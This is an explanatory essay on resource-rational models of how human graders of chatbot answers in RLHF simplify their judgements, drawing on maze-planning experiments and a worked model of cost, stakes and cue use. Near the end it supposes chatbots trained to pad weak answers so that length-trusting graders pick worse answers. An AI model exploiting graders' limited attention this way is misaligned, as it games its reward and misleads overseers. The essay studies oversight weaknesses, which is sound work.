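# Resource-rational models of how graders simplify the AI answers they judge

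## How AI answers are graded, and how limited attention is modelled

Companies that build AI chatbots hire people to judge the chatbots' answers, and they train later versions on those judgements. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such job, which the chip maker NVIDIA commissioned to build a public collection of about 40,000 graded pairs of answers. The grader reads a user's prompt, usually with some earlier conversation, and then an answer from each of two language models. The answers average about 1,700 characters, a little under 300 words. The grader picks one of six verdicts, running from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explains the choice in 10 to 50 words. NVIDIA encouraged graders to check claims with a web search and forbade them to use chatbots.

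Reading two answers of that length once takes about two and a half minutes at an ordinary pace, before any checking. Some employers allow little more time. Google's contractors sometimes had as little as three minutes to grade an answer from Bard, its earlier chatbot, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. Pay can be low too. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) gave online workers $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs of shorter answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) told their workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

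A grader in this position judges a simplified version of each answer, which keeps some features that could affect the grade, such as length, tone or factual correctness, and omits others. The psychological theory of resource rationality bears on which features the grader keeps. It assumes that people use their limited time and attention about as well as those limits allow. The theory grew out of research on human thinking, while most of the evidence about graders comes from machine learning. No study seems to have fitted the theory's models of simplified representation to the grading of AI answers, so applying the theory to graders is an inference.

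### Comparisons, ratings and the choice formula

The most common kind of grading in AI training is pairwise comparison, in which a grader chooses the better of two answers. The main alternative is a rating scale, in which the grader gives each answer its own number. NVIDIA's graders chose between answers and also rated every answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, wordiness and overall helpfulness.

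Ratings carry more information than comparisons, but Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that ratings take more mental effort and that people calibrate them poorly. Comparisons are easier, but they don't record how strongly the grader prefers one answer to the other. In Casper and colleagues' example of why this matters, the grader always values type A answers at 1. The grader values type B answers at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their merit in the other 60% and values them at 0. Type B has an average value of 4, yet type A wins most of the comparisons.

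To learn from choices, researchers need a rule connecting a choice to the quality of the answers. The usual rule is logistic. In the form that appears in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), the probability that a grader prefers answer a to answer b is

$$\Pr(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[u(a)-u(b)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

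where u is the value of an answer to the grader and β is the rationality parameter. If a is better by one unit, a grader with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time and a grader with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and below zero the grader tends to pick the worse answer. Such graders exist. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, of either choosing at random or choosing the worst answer on purpose. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) accordingly gives every worker a separate β between −1 and 1 and estimates it together with the values of the items.

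With β set to 1, the rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical tool since the 1950s. Its extension to many options is called Boltzmann rationality, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes as a model of people's inability to optimise what they truly value. The model does not explain where this inability comes from. Measurement is also a problem because, as *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) explains, doubling all the values and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged. It is therefore impossible to tell from choices alone whether a careful grader faced a small difference in quality or a careless one faced a large difference.

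Standard practice uses one fixed β to represent how noisy the grades are overall. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes letting β vary with how reliable each judgement is likely to be. But noise and neglect affect grades differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answer A is 2 units better than B on accuracy and 1 unit worse on polish. A grader with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time. If β drops to 0.2, A still wins 55% of the time, so with enough graders the better answer comes out ahead. If β is 1 but the grader ignores accuracy, A wins only 27% of the time, and adding more graders of the same kind makes the wrong result look more certain.

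*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robotics paper, includes this sort of neglect in the formula. Each feature gets its own β on each question, and a β of zero removes the feature from the choice. The robot sets these values beforehand, as an assumption about what the person will attend to. The formula can therefore represent neglect, but it doesn't predict which features a person will neglect or when.

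### From grades to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards answers that graders preferred. Casper and colleagues divide it into three steps. Developers first sample answers from the model and collect grades on them. They then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts the score a new answer would get. With pairwise grades, fitting usually means adjusting the predicted scores r to make this quantity as small as possible, summed over all pairs:

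$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

This is the logistic formula again, with β absorbed into the scale of r. Finally the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly with the reward model, commonly with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. (Many papers write β for the strength of that penalty, which is a different quantity.)

Wang and colleagues trained an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, against a reward model built from their English-language grades. Its score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. Another language model scores that test, so the gain reflects another grader's judgement. A reward model learns only from the grades, so if graders ignored correctness and rewarded polish instead, it will learn to predict polish.

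Agreement among graders is only partly reassuring. In three early projects that Casper and colleagues cite, graders agreed with one another or with the researchers 63% to 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues report much better agreement, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but they calculated it after keeping only the three most similar grades for each pair and discarding pairs on which even those differed widely. Graders who all skip the same feature can also agree with one another.

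Language models now do much of the grading too. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) notes that they are fast, cheap and never tired, but that the field had no standard procedure for deciding when a model may replace people. It proposes a statistical test for this. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled every turn of a conversation. A model grader giving yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.93 on the turns where all five agreed and about 0.76 where they were most divided. All five agreed on only a quarter of the items. Human and model grading are also not always separate. Cox reports that firms supplying graders to OpenAI, on projects that can involve more than ten thousand contractors, have dismissed people for letting AI do the work.

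### From bounded rationality to resource rationality

The theory begins with Herbert Simon, who objected in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that economists assumed people have knowledge and computing power that nobody has. He proposed instead that people look through their options until they find one that is good enough, which he soon named satisficing. How well this works depends as much on the environment as on the person.

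John Anderson's *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990) introduced a method called rational analysis. The researcher states what a mental faculty is for, describes the environment it works in, assumes as little as possible about mental limits, derives the best behaviour and compares it with what people do. Anderson argued that forgetting follows the falling odds that an old fact will be needed again.

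Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, put the limits back at the centre. For them the standard is the best program that a person's bounded mental machinery can run, which may be a good deal worse than the best program imaginable. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015), in a paper with the same main title, connected the idea to computer science, where a program also has to settle whether further calculation is worth the delay. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, drew these strands into one procedure. In simplified form, a person uses the strategy h, out of those the mind can carry out, that maximises

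$$\mathbb{E}[u(h)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(h)]$$

that is, the expected worth of the result minus the expected time and effort. Experiments on planning have since applied the same trade to construals, simplified representations of a task that keep some details and drop others.

The formula counts what a result is worth to the grader, which may be far from what the developer wants. Suppose a grader could spend two minutes looking up a citation, one citation in twenty is false, and the pay is the same whether or not the grader catches it. Unless the grader cares about the result for some other reason, skipping the look-up maximises the formula. Casper and colleagues make the same point without the formula, noting that payment per example gives graders a reason to cut corners.

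A list of biases can record that graders overlook false citations, but resource-rational analysis derives this behaviour from the effort of checking and the grader's goal. It therefore also implies when graders should overlook fewer false citations, for example when catching errors is more rewarding or when the source text is beside the claim.

Critics object that a theorist who can choose the costs freely can make almost any behaviour look optimal. This objection is fair when a model's costs are inferred from the behaviour it is meant to explain. Researchers can address it by measuring or changing the costs and stakes separately and checking whether behaviour changes as the model predicts. Another objection is that finding the best strategy would itself take effort, as would deciding how to find it, and so on without end. Lieder and Griffiths answer that evolution and learning can find much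 of the strategy beforehand.

Rational inattention, a related theory from economics, leads to the same choice formula. Matějka and McKay (2015) modelled a person for whom gathering information takes effort in proportion to the uncertainty it removes. If the options look alike beforehand, this person chooses by the logistic rule, with β equal to one divided by the effort required per unit of information. A low β, which RLHF treats as noise, may then mean that examining the answers takes a lot of effort.

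### Visible cues and hidden quality

A grader who leaves correctness unchecked still has to choose, and must go on something. The psychologist Egon Brunswik described this predicament in the middle of the last century with what became known as the lens model. A judge cannot see the quality of interest and infers it from cues, features that are cheap to see and that serve as signs of it. Each cue has two relations worth measuring. Its validity is how strongly it correlates with true quality, and its weight is how much it moves the judgement. Later researchers condensed the model into an equation. Leaving out one term that is usually small, it reads

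$$r = G \times R_e \times R_s$$

Here r is the correlation between the grader's judgements and true quality, R_e is how well the cues together predict quality, R_s is how consistently the grader follows the cues, and G is how closely the grader's weighting of the cues matches the best one. A grader with G = 0.9 and R_s = 0.8, working from cues with R_e = 0.6, has an accuracy of r = 0.43. If the cues become less informative, accuracy falls even if the grader's weighting and consistency stay the same.

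Policy capturing estimates how much weight a judge gives each cue by statistically analysing many judgements of items whose cues vary. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, applied this kind of analysis to PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. They measured twelve features of each answer and compared only answers to the same prompt, so that differences between questions or people could not be mistaken for effects of the features.

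Before rating any answers, PRISM participants rated the importance of factual answers at 89 out of 100 on average. Yet their ratings were associated with length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey did not cover, at least as strongly as with text measures designed to match the qualities it did cover. Those text measures are crude, and Chen and colleagues caution that a mismatch between stated and captured weights can come from poor measurement as well as poor self-knowledge. The median participant held only six conversations, too few to estimate any one person's weights reliably. PRISM also has no independent score for the quality of each answer, so the captured weights show how participants rated answers but not whether the cues are valid signs of quality.

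### Human error and oversight

*Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists systematic human error as its first problem. The problem is set in a case where a model is trained on the judgements of people who know less about the task than it does. For example, a grader may be unable to tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. The outputs have a true quality that someone could in principle establish, and the Institute asks how training can aim at that quality when graders have limited attention and biases.

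Several of the Institute's questions are about how graders use limited effort. One is whether giving graders more time to reflect would improve training, even though they would then produce fewer judgements. Another is whether people judging AI outputs follow the best policy, which the Institute notes is to spend little time on very easy or very hard choices. People can use an expert's tone, confidence or crispness to judge how far to trust them without being experts themselves, and the Institute also asks whether similar signals exist for AI models and could help graders.

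Graders miss some errors however much effort they make. Saunders and colleagues (2022), cited by Casper and colleagues, found that people missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time. For those graders, the effort needed to find the missed errors was in effect infinite, so a longer deadline would not have helped.

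## The maze experiments: leaving obstacles out of a plan

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, used mazes to test whether people trade accuracy against effort when they simplify a task. In a maze, a researcher can list every element that a person might keep or drop and calculate how dropping each one would change the route. Participants saw the whole maze on a screen, moved a dot to a goal and answered questions about the obstacles. They remembered the obstacles that mattered to a good plan better than those that didn't. Later experiments have repeated the finding but cast doubt on the explanation for it.

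### A construal and a plan within it

Earlier theories of problem solving, such as the one Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1972, assumed that people hold a full picture of the task, which in chess would be the board, all the pieces and the rules. In these theories, people save effort by limiting their search for a move, for instance by looking only a few moves ahead. Ho and colleagues' theory, called value-guided construal, lets the picture itself vary. A person makes two nested choices. The outer choice is a construal, here the set of obstacles to keep in mind. The inner choice is a plan, the best route through the maze as the construal depicts it. The person then follows the plan in the real maze, where the omitted obstacles still block the way.

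The value of representation scores a construal by how well its plan works in the real maze, minus the mental cost of holding it:

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

Here c is the construal, π_c is the best plan under that construal, and U is the payoff from using the plan in the real maze. C(c) is the mental effort the construal requires, which Ho and colleagues set equal to the number of obstacles it keeps. Each step before the goal subtracts one point from the payoff.

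Suppose the start and the goal are in the same row, six squares apart. Obstacle A stands across the direct line, and the shortest way round it takes ten steps. Obstacle B is in a far corner. A person who leaves out A plans to go straight ahead, hits A and, because the plan still says to go straight ahead, keeps pushing against it. The model shrinks the weight of each later step by 1%, so pushing for ever costs 100 points instead of an infinite number. (The table ignores this discount on the ten-step route, where it makes little difference.)

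| Obstacles kept | Payoff of the plan | Mental cost | Value of representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| A | −10 | 1 | −11 |
| B | −100 | 1 | −101 |
| A and B | −10 | 2 | −12 |

The best construal keeps A and drops B. People need not always find it, so the model chooses among construals by the logistic rule extended to many options:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\text{VOR}(c)}{\alpha}\right)$$

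A smaller α means fewer mistakes. Ho and colleagues used α = 0.1 for the predictions they registered in advance, which makes a construal about 22,000 times as likely as one that is a single point worse. They predicted how aware people would be of an obstacle by adding up the probabilities of all the construals that contain it. In the small maze, this sum is almost 1 for obstacle A and almost 0 for obstacle B.

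In this scoring, keeping one obstacle in mind lowers a plan's score by as much as walking one extra step. This equivalence is an assumption, since the experiments did not measure mental effort. But Ho and colleagues registered their predictions beforehand, so they could not adjust the penalty afterwards to fit the behaviour. This partly answers the objection that resource-rational models can fit anything.

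### What people remembered

The first experiment used twelve mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each had the same black cross of walls in the centre and seven blue obstacles that differed from maze to maze. Ho and colleagues recruited participants online and analysed data from 161 of them. Participants earned ten cents for each maze they finished without delay. After each maze, they saw it again with each of the seven obstacles highlighted in turn, and for each one answered "How aware of the highlighted obstacle were you at any point?" on an eight-point scale.

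Awareness, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rose by 0.133 for each standard deviation increase in the model's predicted probability. Ho and colleagues also split the 84 obstacles into high and low groups, once by predicted probability and once by average awareness. The two groupings were associated, with an effect size of w = 0.52, which is large by the usual convention.

In this version, people could have noticed obstacles while moving past them rather than while planning. A second experiment therefore hid the obstacles as soon as the participant took a first step, although they still blocked the dot. In this experiment, awareness rose by 0.115 per standard deviation. On half of the trials, the maze ended after two steps and the questions came immediately, before participants had carried out most of their plan. On those trials, awareness rose by 0.106 per standard deviation.

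Another difficulty is that obstacles that matter usually lie near the route, so people might simply remember whatever is close to where they went. Ho and colleagues therefore designed four critical mazes in which some important obstacles lay far from the best path. A distant obstacle can matter because it closes off a tempting alternative. A person has to keep it in mind to avoid heading for that alternative and getting stuck, even though the best path never goes near it.

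The critical mazes also allowed a stricter memory test. After finishing, 78 participants saw a grid with only two obstacles, one green and one yellow, and had to say which one had been in the maze. Each standard deviation increase in predicted probability multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.9. It also raised confidence in the answer by 0.104 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a separate group's awareness ratings by 0.175.

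All of these measures come after planning. To observe planning as it happened, Ho and colleagues covered the obstacles and let participants uncover each one by moving the mouse over it. They tested 167 people on the ordinary mazes and 179 on the critical mazes. An increase of one standard deviation in an obstacle's predicted probability roughly doubled the odds that a participant uncovered it. On the critical mazes, participants also looked at the obstacle about 45% longer for the same increase.

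### Rival explanations and people who did not plan

Ho and colleagues tested ten rival predictors of which obstacles people would notice. Two came from computer search methods that try out routes without simplifying the maze, and so hit some obstacles more often than others. Two came from theories in which people represent places by where they tend to lead, or plan routes through bottlenecks. The other six were simpler, such as an obstacle's distance from the start, the goal, the centre or the path the participant took.

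The researchers put all the predictors into one statistical model, then removed them one at a time. The table shows how much the fit worsened after each removal, measured by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which also penalises a model for having more predictors. A larger number means the predictor added more to the fit beyond what the others provided.

| Measure | Loss without value-guided construal | Largest loss without a rival | Which rival |
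|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, ordinary mazes | 499 | 1,080 | Distance to path taken |
| Awareness, planned up front | 280 | 508 | Distance to path taken |
| Awareness, stopped after two steps | 204 | 244 | Distance to best path |
| Recall accuracy, critical mazes | 112 | 6 | Distance to path taken |
| Recall confidence, critical mazes | 179 | 9 | Distance to centre |
| Awareness, critical mazes | 484 | 72 | Distance to path taken |
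| Uncovering, ordinary mazes | 292 | 163 | Distance to best path |
| Viewing time, ordinary mazes | 175 | 113 | Distance to bottleneck |
| Uncovering, critical mazes | 181 | 94 | Overlap with likely route |
| Viewing time, critical mazes | 249 | 38 | Distance to centre |

On the ordinary mazes, closeness to a path explains reported awareness better than value-guided construal does, which isn't surprising, since people are aware of what they pass. The critical mazes are more informative because the obstacles relevant to the plan aren't always the ones close to the path. In the recall test on those mazes, closeness contributes almost nothing.

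Two other groups saw the same mazes without having to plan. One group looked at each maze for as long as an original participant had, and pressed a key if a red dot appeared. The other followed a trail of crumbs along the path an original participant had taken. Both groups then answered the same questions. If looking at the maze or moving through it were enough to explain what the planners remembered, these groups should have remembered the same obstacles.

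When Ho and colleagues adjusted for the two control groups' answers, the effect of the model's prediction on confidence fell from 0.104 to 0.039, while its effect on recall accuracy fell only from 0.65 to 0.58 in log-odds. Planning therefore changes which obstacles people can place correctly, though part of the pattern in their confidence comes from seeing the maze and moving through it.

The experiments show that people selectively notice and remember what matters to a plan, even when it is far from where they go. Ho and colleagues also conclude that people "optimally balance" complexity and usefulness, but the evidence for that is weaker. People's awareness of obstacles rises and falls with the model's predictions, but it could do so even if they regularly kept too many obstacles or too few in their plans. The experiments did not test what happens when an obstacle becomes harder to represent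 or a good route becomes more valuable. Ho and colleagues list how time limits and the computation required affect people's plans among the open questions. This question is important for graders of AI answers because their time and pay vary widely.

### Finding a construal without first solving the maze

To find the best construal, Ho and colleagues' program went through all 128 subsets of the seven obstacles, planned a route for each, and scored that route in the full maze. A person who did the same would work far harder than one who kept all seven obstacles in mind and planned once. This is an example of the regress that critics of resource-rational theories point to. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, call the conclusion paradoxical.

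Ho and colleagues used their program to find the best construal, not to describe what people do. They left the question of how people get near it to later research. Learning is one possible answer, as it is to the general objection. In TheScienceBreaker's *How do people see, simplify, and solve problems?*, Ho gives the example of a chess player who knows that the queen is the strongest piece and so considers construals that include it. Chen and colleagues object that such learned shortcuts don't carry over easily to new tasks. The mazes were new to the participants. Another proposal is that people look for the best plan within a time budget, but this can waste effort on construals they then discard.

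Ho also suggests starting with the simplest construal and adding details as they become necessary. Chen and colleagues turned a version of this idea into a model called Just-in-Time. The model begins with only the start, the goal and the central walls, and plans a route. It simulates following the route one square at a time, checking the real maze just ahead. If an obstacle is in the next square, the model adds it to the construal and plans again from there. Obstacles that have not been needed for a while may drop out of memory.

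In the small maze above, this model starts in a straight line, reaches A, adds it to the construal and goes around it. It never comes near B, so it leaves B out. It therefore arrives at the best construal without comparing any construals.

However, the two theories sometimes make different predictions. Suppose a maze has two routes that look equally short, but an obstacle blocks one near the end. Value-guided construal always keeps that obstacle, because leaving it out could lead to a bad plan. The Just-in-Time model keeps it only if the imagined path happens to start along the blocked route.

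Chen and colleagues compared the Just-in-Time model with value-guided construal on the data from Ho and colleagues' experiments. Both models predicted recall about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. They differed more in predicting which obstacles people uncovered with the mouse. The Just-in-Time model's predictions correlated 0.88 with behaviour on the ordinary mazes and 0.95 on the critical ones, against 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. On 40 randomly generated mazes, the Just-in-Time model also kept fewer objects on average, without producing worse plans.

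The clearest test came from a different task, in which participants saw a ball above an array of bumpers and predicted which of five buckets it would fall into. Chen and colleagues then tested participants' memory for individual bumpers. In some scenes, the ball would hit a certain bumper but land in the same bucket with or without it. Value-guided construal should leave out such a bumper because it doesn't affect the answer. In other scenes, the ball would hit a bumper only about half the time, but the hit would greatly change where the ball landed, so value-guided construal should include that bumper.

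People instead remembered the bumpers that the ball would hit, including those that made no difference, better than the ones that might have changed the outcome. Memory correlated 0.84 with the Just-in-Time model's predictions and −0.65 with those of value-guided construal. Chen and colleagues had fitted both models' settings to an earlier experiment and did not adjust them for this one.

This changes how to interpret the maze results. In a typical maze, the obstacles that matter to a plan are mostly the ones a person encounters while planning, so people could remember an obstacle for either reason. When the important objects aren't the ones encountered, at least in the falling-ball task, people remember the ones they encountered. They can therefore miss something important because they never came across it while thinking.

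The Just-in-Time model has so far been tested in easy settings. In both tasks, the whole scene stays in view, only one object moves, and things affect each other only when they are close together. A quick look ahead is enough to find the next relevant object. Chen and colleagues think that the approach could extend to more abstract reasoning, and that in familiar situations people may combine it with construals they have already learned.

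### Keeping a construal after it stops working

People often face a series of similar tasks and can carry a construal over from one to the next. Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023), in *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, study when this causes mistakes. They connect it to functional fixedness, a failure that the psychologist Karl Duncker described in the 1940s. Duncker gave people a candle, matches and a box of tacks and asked them to fix the lit candle to a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people missed this because they saw the box only as a container for the tacks.

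Ho, Cohen and Griffiths ran two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, using mazes whose blocks had notches in them. Thinking of a block as one solid obstacle was simpler than thinking of it as a block with a notch, which took more effort. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ho writes that people ignored the notches at first, when they were of little use, and went on ignoring them in later mazes where they offered shortcuts.

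The explanation adds a second penalty to value-guided construal, for switching from one kind of representation to another. In an invented example, suppose that using a notch saves four steps, worth one point each, and that the penalties are one point for keeping the notch in mind and five for starting to notice notches. Someone who already notices notches gains three points by using this one. Someone used to solid blocks would lose two points by switching, so they don't switch. Two people with the same abilities can therefore construe the same maze differently because of the mazes they saw earlier.

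A model that included both kinds of effort accounted for the participants' good choices, bad choices and reaction times. Their behaviour is rational only in a limited sense, though, because a person who expects many more mazes with useful notches would benefit from making the effort to switch once. In this example, the benefit would make up for that effort after the second maze.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, allow for habits and eye-catching objects in a more general way. They add a bias term H to the choice of construal, which becomes

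$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\text{VOR}(c) + H(c)\big)$$

A positive H makes a construal more likely than its usefulness warrants, and a negative H makes it less likely. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of driving on ice. A driver from North Dakota may have learned to look out for ice by default, while one from southern California may have learned to ignore it. On a simulated road with two icy patches, a driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice drove over the first patch but avoided the second. A driver with a bias ten times as strong drove over both, at the risk of sliding into parked cars. A strong enough habit can thus outweigh usefulness, although these drivers were simulated. Banerjee and colleagues used them to develop a method for inferring attention from behaviour.

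### Where attention departs from the optimum

Visual attention has limits unrelated to usefulness. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues looked for the effects of these limits in two of Ho and colleagues' datasets and in a new laboratory experiment with 35 people. The new participants had six seconds to study each maze while an eye tracker checked that they kept looking at the centre.

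In data from the first maze experiment, people who were more aware of an obstacle's two nearest neighbours were also more aware of the obstacle itself, even after da Silva Castanheira and colleagues accounted for its relevance. People who were more aware of the most distant obstacles were less aware of it. So an irrelevant obstacle could enter someone's construal just because it was next to a relevant one, and a relevant obstacle could be left out because it was surrounded by irrelevant ones.

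People came closer to the optimum when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or all on the right. Some people tended to concentrate on one half of the maze consistently across mazes, whether or not that half contained the relevant obstacles. In three of the new mazes, participants on average favoured the wrong side.

Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues built these limits into the theory by averaging each obstacle's predicted relevance with that of its neighbours up to three squares away. The revised model fitted awareness better in all three datasets. In the new experiment, the improvement came entirely from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides. When the relevant obstacles were all on one side, the original model did as well or better.

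Most of this evidence consists of people's reports of what they were aware of, and a reviewer for the journal eLife asked why such reports should count as a measure of attention. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found that the obstacles with high awareness ratings were largely the ones that other participants had recalled accurately (a correlation of 0.86) or uncovered with the mouse (0.76). The reviewer also suggested that people might just be tracing the route with their attention. The critical mazes suggest this isn't the full explanation, because people remembered important obstacles far from the route better than unimportant ones close to it.

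Participants in the new experiment finished faster on the trials where their awareness of obstacles departed further from the predictions of value-guided construal, which does not fit well with the claim that people simplify optimally. Nearly everyone solved the mazes quickly and by a near-optimal path, so a poor construal could do little harm, and da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suspect that the layout of the mazes affected both speed and awareness. Another possible explanation is that the formula counts the effort of keeping each obstacle in mind but not the effort of sorting relevant obstacles from irrelevant ones. Taking in a whole cluster may be quicker than picking out the two obstacles in it that matter.

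## A model of which features a grader keeps, and its predictions

Value-guided construal, the theory behind the maze experiments, becomes a model of grading with a few changes. The details a person keeps or drops become features of an answer, and the payoff becomes a correct verdict. The model predicts when a grader will skip a feature and what the grader will rely on instead.

### The grading model

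A grader compares two answers, one of which is better by whatever standard the developer wants the verdict to follow. The grader assesses a set of features F and picks the answer that those features favour. The value of using that set is

$$V(F) = s \times P(F) - \sum_{i \in F} c_i$$

Here s, the stakes, is how much more a correct verdict is worth to the grader than a wrong one. P(F) is the share of pairs on which a grader who uses F well picks the better answer, and c_i is the effort of assessing feature i. The model assumes that graders tend towards the set with the highest V.

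Like the value of representation, V is a payoff minus a penalty for mental effort. In the maze model of Ho and colleagues, every obstacle adds one point to the penalty. The features of an answer differ far more in the effort they take. A grader can see at a glance which answer is longer but may need minutes to look up a citation, so each feature needs its own penalty.

The maze model also picks a new construal for every maze, after testing each candidate in the full maze. A grader cannot do the same with a pair of answers, because scoring a set of features on that pair would require knowing which answer is better. In the grading model, the grader instead settles on a set that has worked well on average over many earlier pairs. This matches the definition of a resource-rational strategy in *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020), which scores a strategy over a whole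 environment of problems. Reusing the set also eases the regress problem, since the grader doesn't have to search for the best set again on every pair. But a set chosen for the average pair can fail badly on an unusual one.

Another change is that grading is inference, not planning. The elements of Ho and colleagues' construals are causes and their effects, so a person who leaves out an important obstacle bumps into it. Features of an answer are evidence about its quality, and a grader who doesn't check a false citation moves on to the next pair without learning of the mistake. One piece of evidence can also partly substitute for another. If well-organised answers are more often correct, a grader can rely partly on organisation instead of checking, whereas remembering one obstacle doesn't help a person get round another.

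### A worked example

Suppose a grader can look at length, check the facts, do both or do neither. All numbers below are illustrative. Across pairs of answers, the difference in length correlates at 0.3 with the difference in quality, and the result of a fact check correlates at 0.8. Noticing length takes 0.01 units of effort.

To turn a correlation r into a success rate, assume that the cue difference and the quality difference both follow bell curves centred on zero. A grader who always goes with the cue is right when the two differences have the same sign. The probability of that is

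$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

The formula has a geometric explanation. If each pair of answers is plotted with the cue difference on one axis and the part of the quality difference unrelated to the cue on the other, both in standard units, the pairs form a round cloud. One line through its centre divides the pairs by which answer the cue favours, and another divides them by which answer is better. The lines meet at an angle of arccos(r), and the grader is wrong only in the two wedges where the cue favours the worse answer. These wedges hold a share arccos(r)/π of the pairs, and subtracting that share from 1 gives the formula. When r = 0, the lines cross at right angles and the grader is wrong half the time.

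A grader that uses only length is therefore correct 59.7% of the time, and one that uses only a fact check is correct 79.5% of the time. If the errors of the two cues are independent, we can combine the cues by adding r²/(1 − r²) for each. The total is 0.099 + 1.778 = 1.877, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.808 and a success rate of 79.9%.

| Features used | Correct verdicts | Value at stakes 1, fact check costs 0.10 | Value at stakes 1, fact check costs 0.30 | Value at stakes 2, fact check costs 0.30 |
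|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Length | 59.7% | 0.587 | 0.587 | 1.184 |
| Facts | 79.5% | 0.695 | 0.495 | 1.290 |
| Both | 79.9% | 0.689 | 0.489 | 1.289 |

Once the grader checks facts, also considering length improves accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. At stakes of 1, that gain is worth 0.004, less than the 0.01 in effort needed to notice length, so the grader ignores length. If checking facts takes more than about 0.21 in effort, the grader does better by using length alone. Doubling the stakes raises that limit to about 0.41. If a correct verdict is worth ten minutes of effort at stakes of 1, noticing length takes six seconds, and the grader checks facts if doing so takes less than about two minutes, or four minutes at double the stakes.

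If the grader had no length cue and could only check or guess, the fact check would be worth making at any cost up to 0.30. An easy-to-use and mildly useful cue therefore makes a grader less willing to check, even though the check is just as informative.

Now suppose that AI training teaches chatbots to pad weak answers, and the correlation between length and quality falls from 0.3 to −0.2. A grader who still goes by length alone is right only 43.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. Because this grader still believes in the old correlation, they also still decide that a fact check isn't worth its cost of 0.25, although it would now raise accuracy by 36 percentage points.

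### Five predictions

A grader keeps the fact check only if the accuracy it adds, multiplied by the stakes, exceeds the cost of the check. The cost prediction is therefore that graders will leave out a feature more often when time pressure, difficulty or lack of expertise makes it harder to check. The prediction fails if a feature becomes much harder to check but graders rely on it as much as before. A small increase in cost is a weak test, because it may not change what a grader does. In the example, the grader keeps the fact check when its cost rises from 0.05 to 0.15, because both values are below the limit. A fair test needs a wide range of costs or many graders with different limits.

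The stakes prediction comes from the same comparison. The more a correct grade is worth, the more often graders should check features that take more effort to assess. If substantial rewards for correct verdicts did not have this effect, that would count against the model. The reward has to depend on being correct, because a higher hourly wage adds the same amount to every row of the table and leaves the best row unchanged. A bonus for agreeing with other graders could even backfire, because graders who all go by length will agree with one another.

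Experiments on gambling support both predictions in a setting where the researcher sets the fee for information. In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022), 2,368 people chose among six gambles with hidden payoffs and paid a fee in points for each payoff they uncovered. Across fifty combinations of fee, stakes and odds, people uncovered more payoffs when the stakes were higher and fewer when the fee was higher. As the fee rose from one point to eight, they also more often used a very frugal strategy, in which they looked only at payoffs for the most likely outcome and stopped at the first one that was good enough. Graders may adjust less well than these participants did, because judging how long a citation will take to verify is harder than responding to a stated fee.

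People also simplify less when a task requires more detail. In three experiments described in *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), participants judged which colour was most common in an array of circles. When the task was easy, their behaviour fitted a model that kept only the most likely colour. As the task required more information about the other colours, the best-fitting model kept the top two and then the whole distribution. Their earlier simplification was therefore not caused by a fixed limit on what they could take in.

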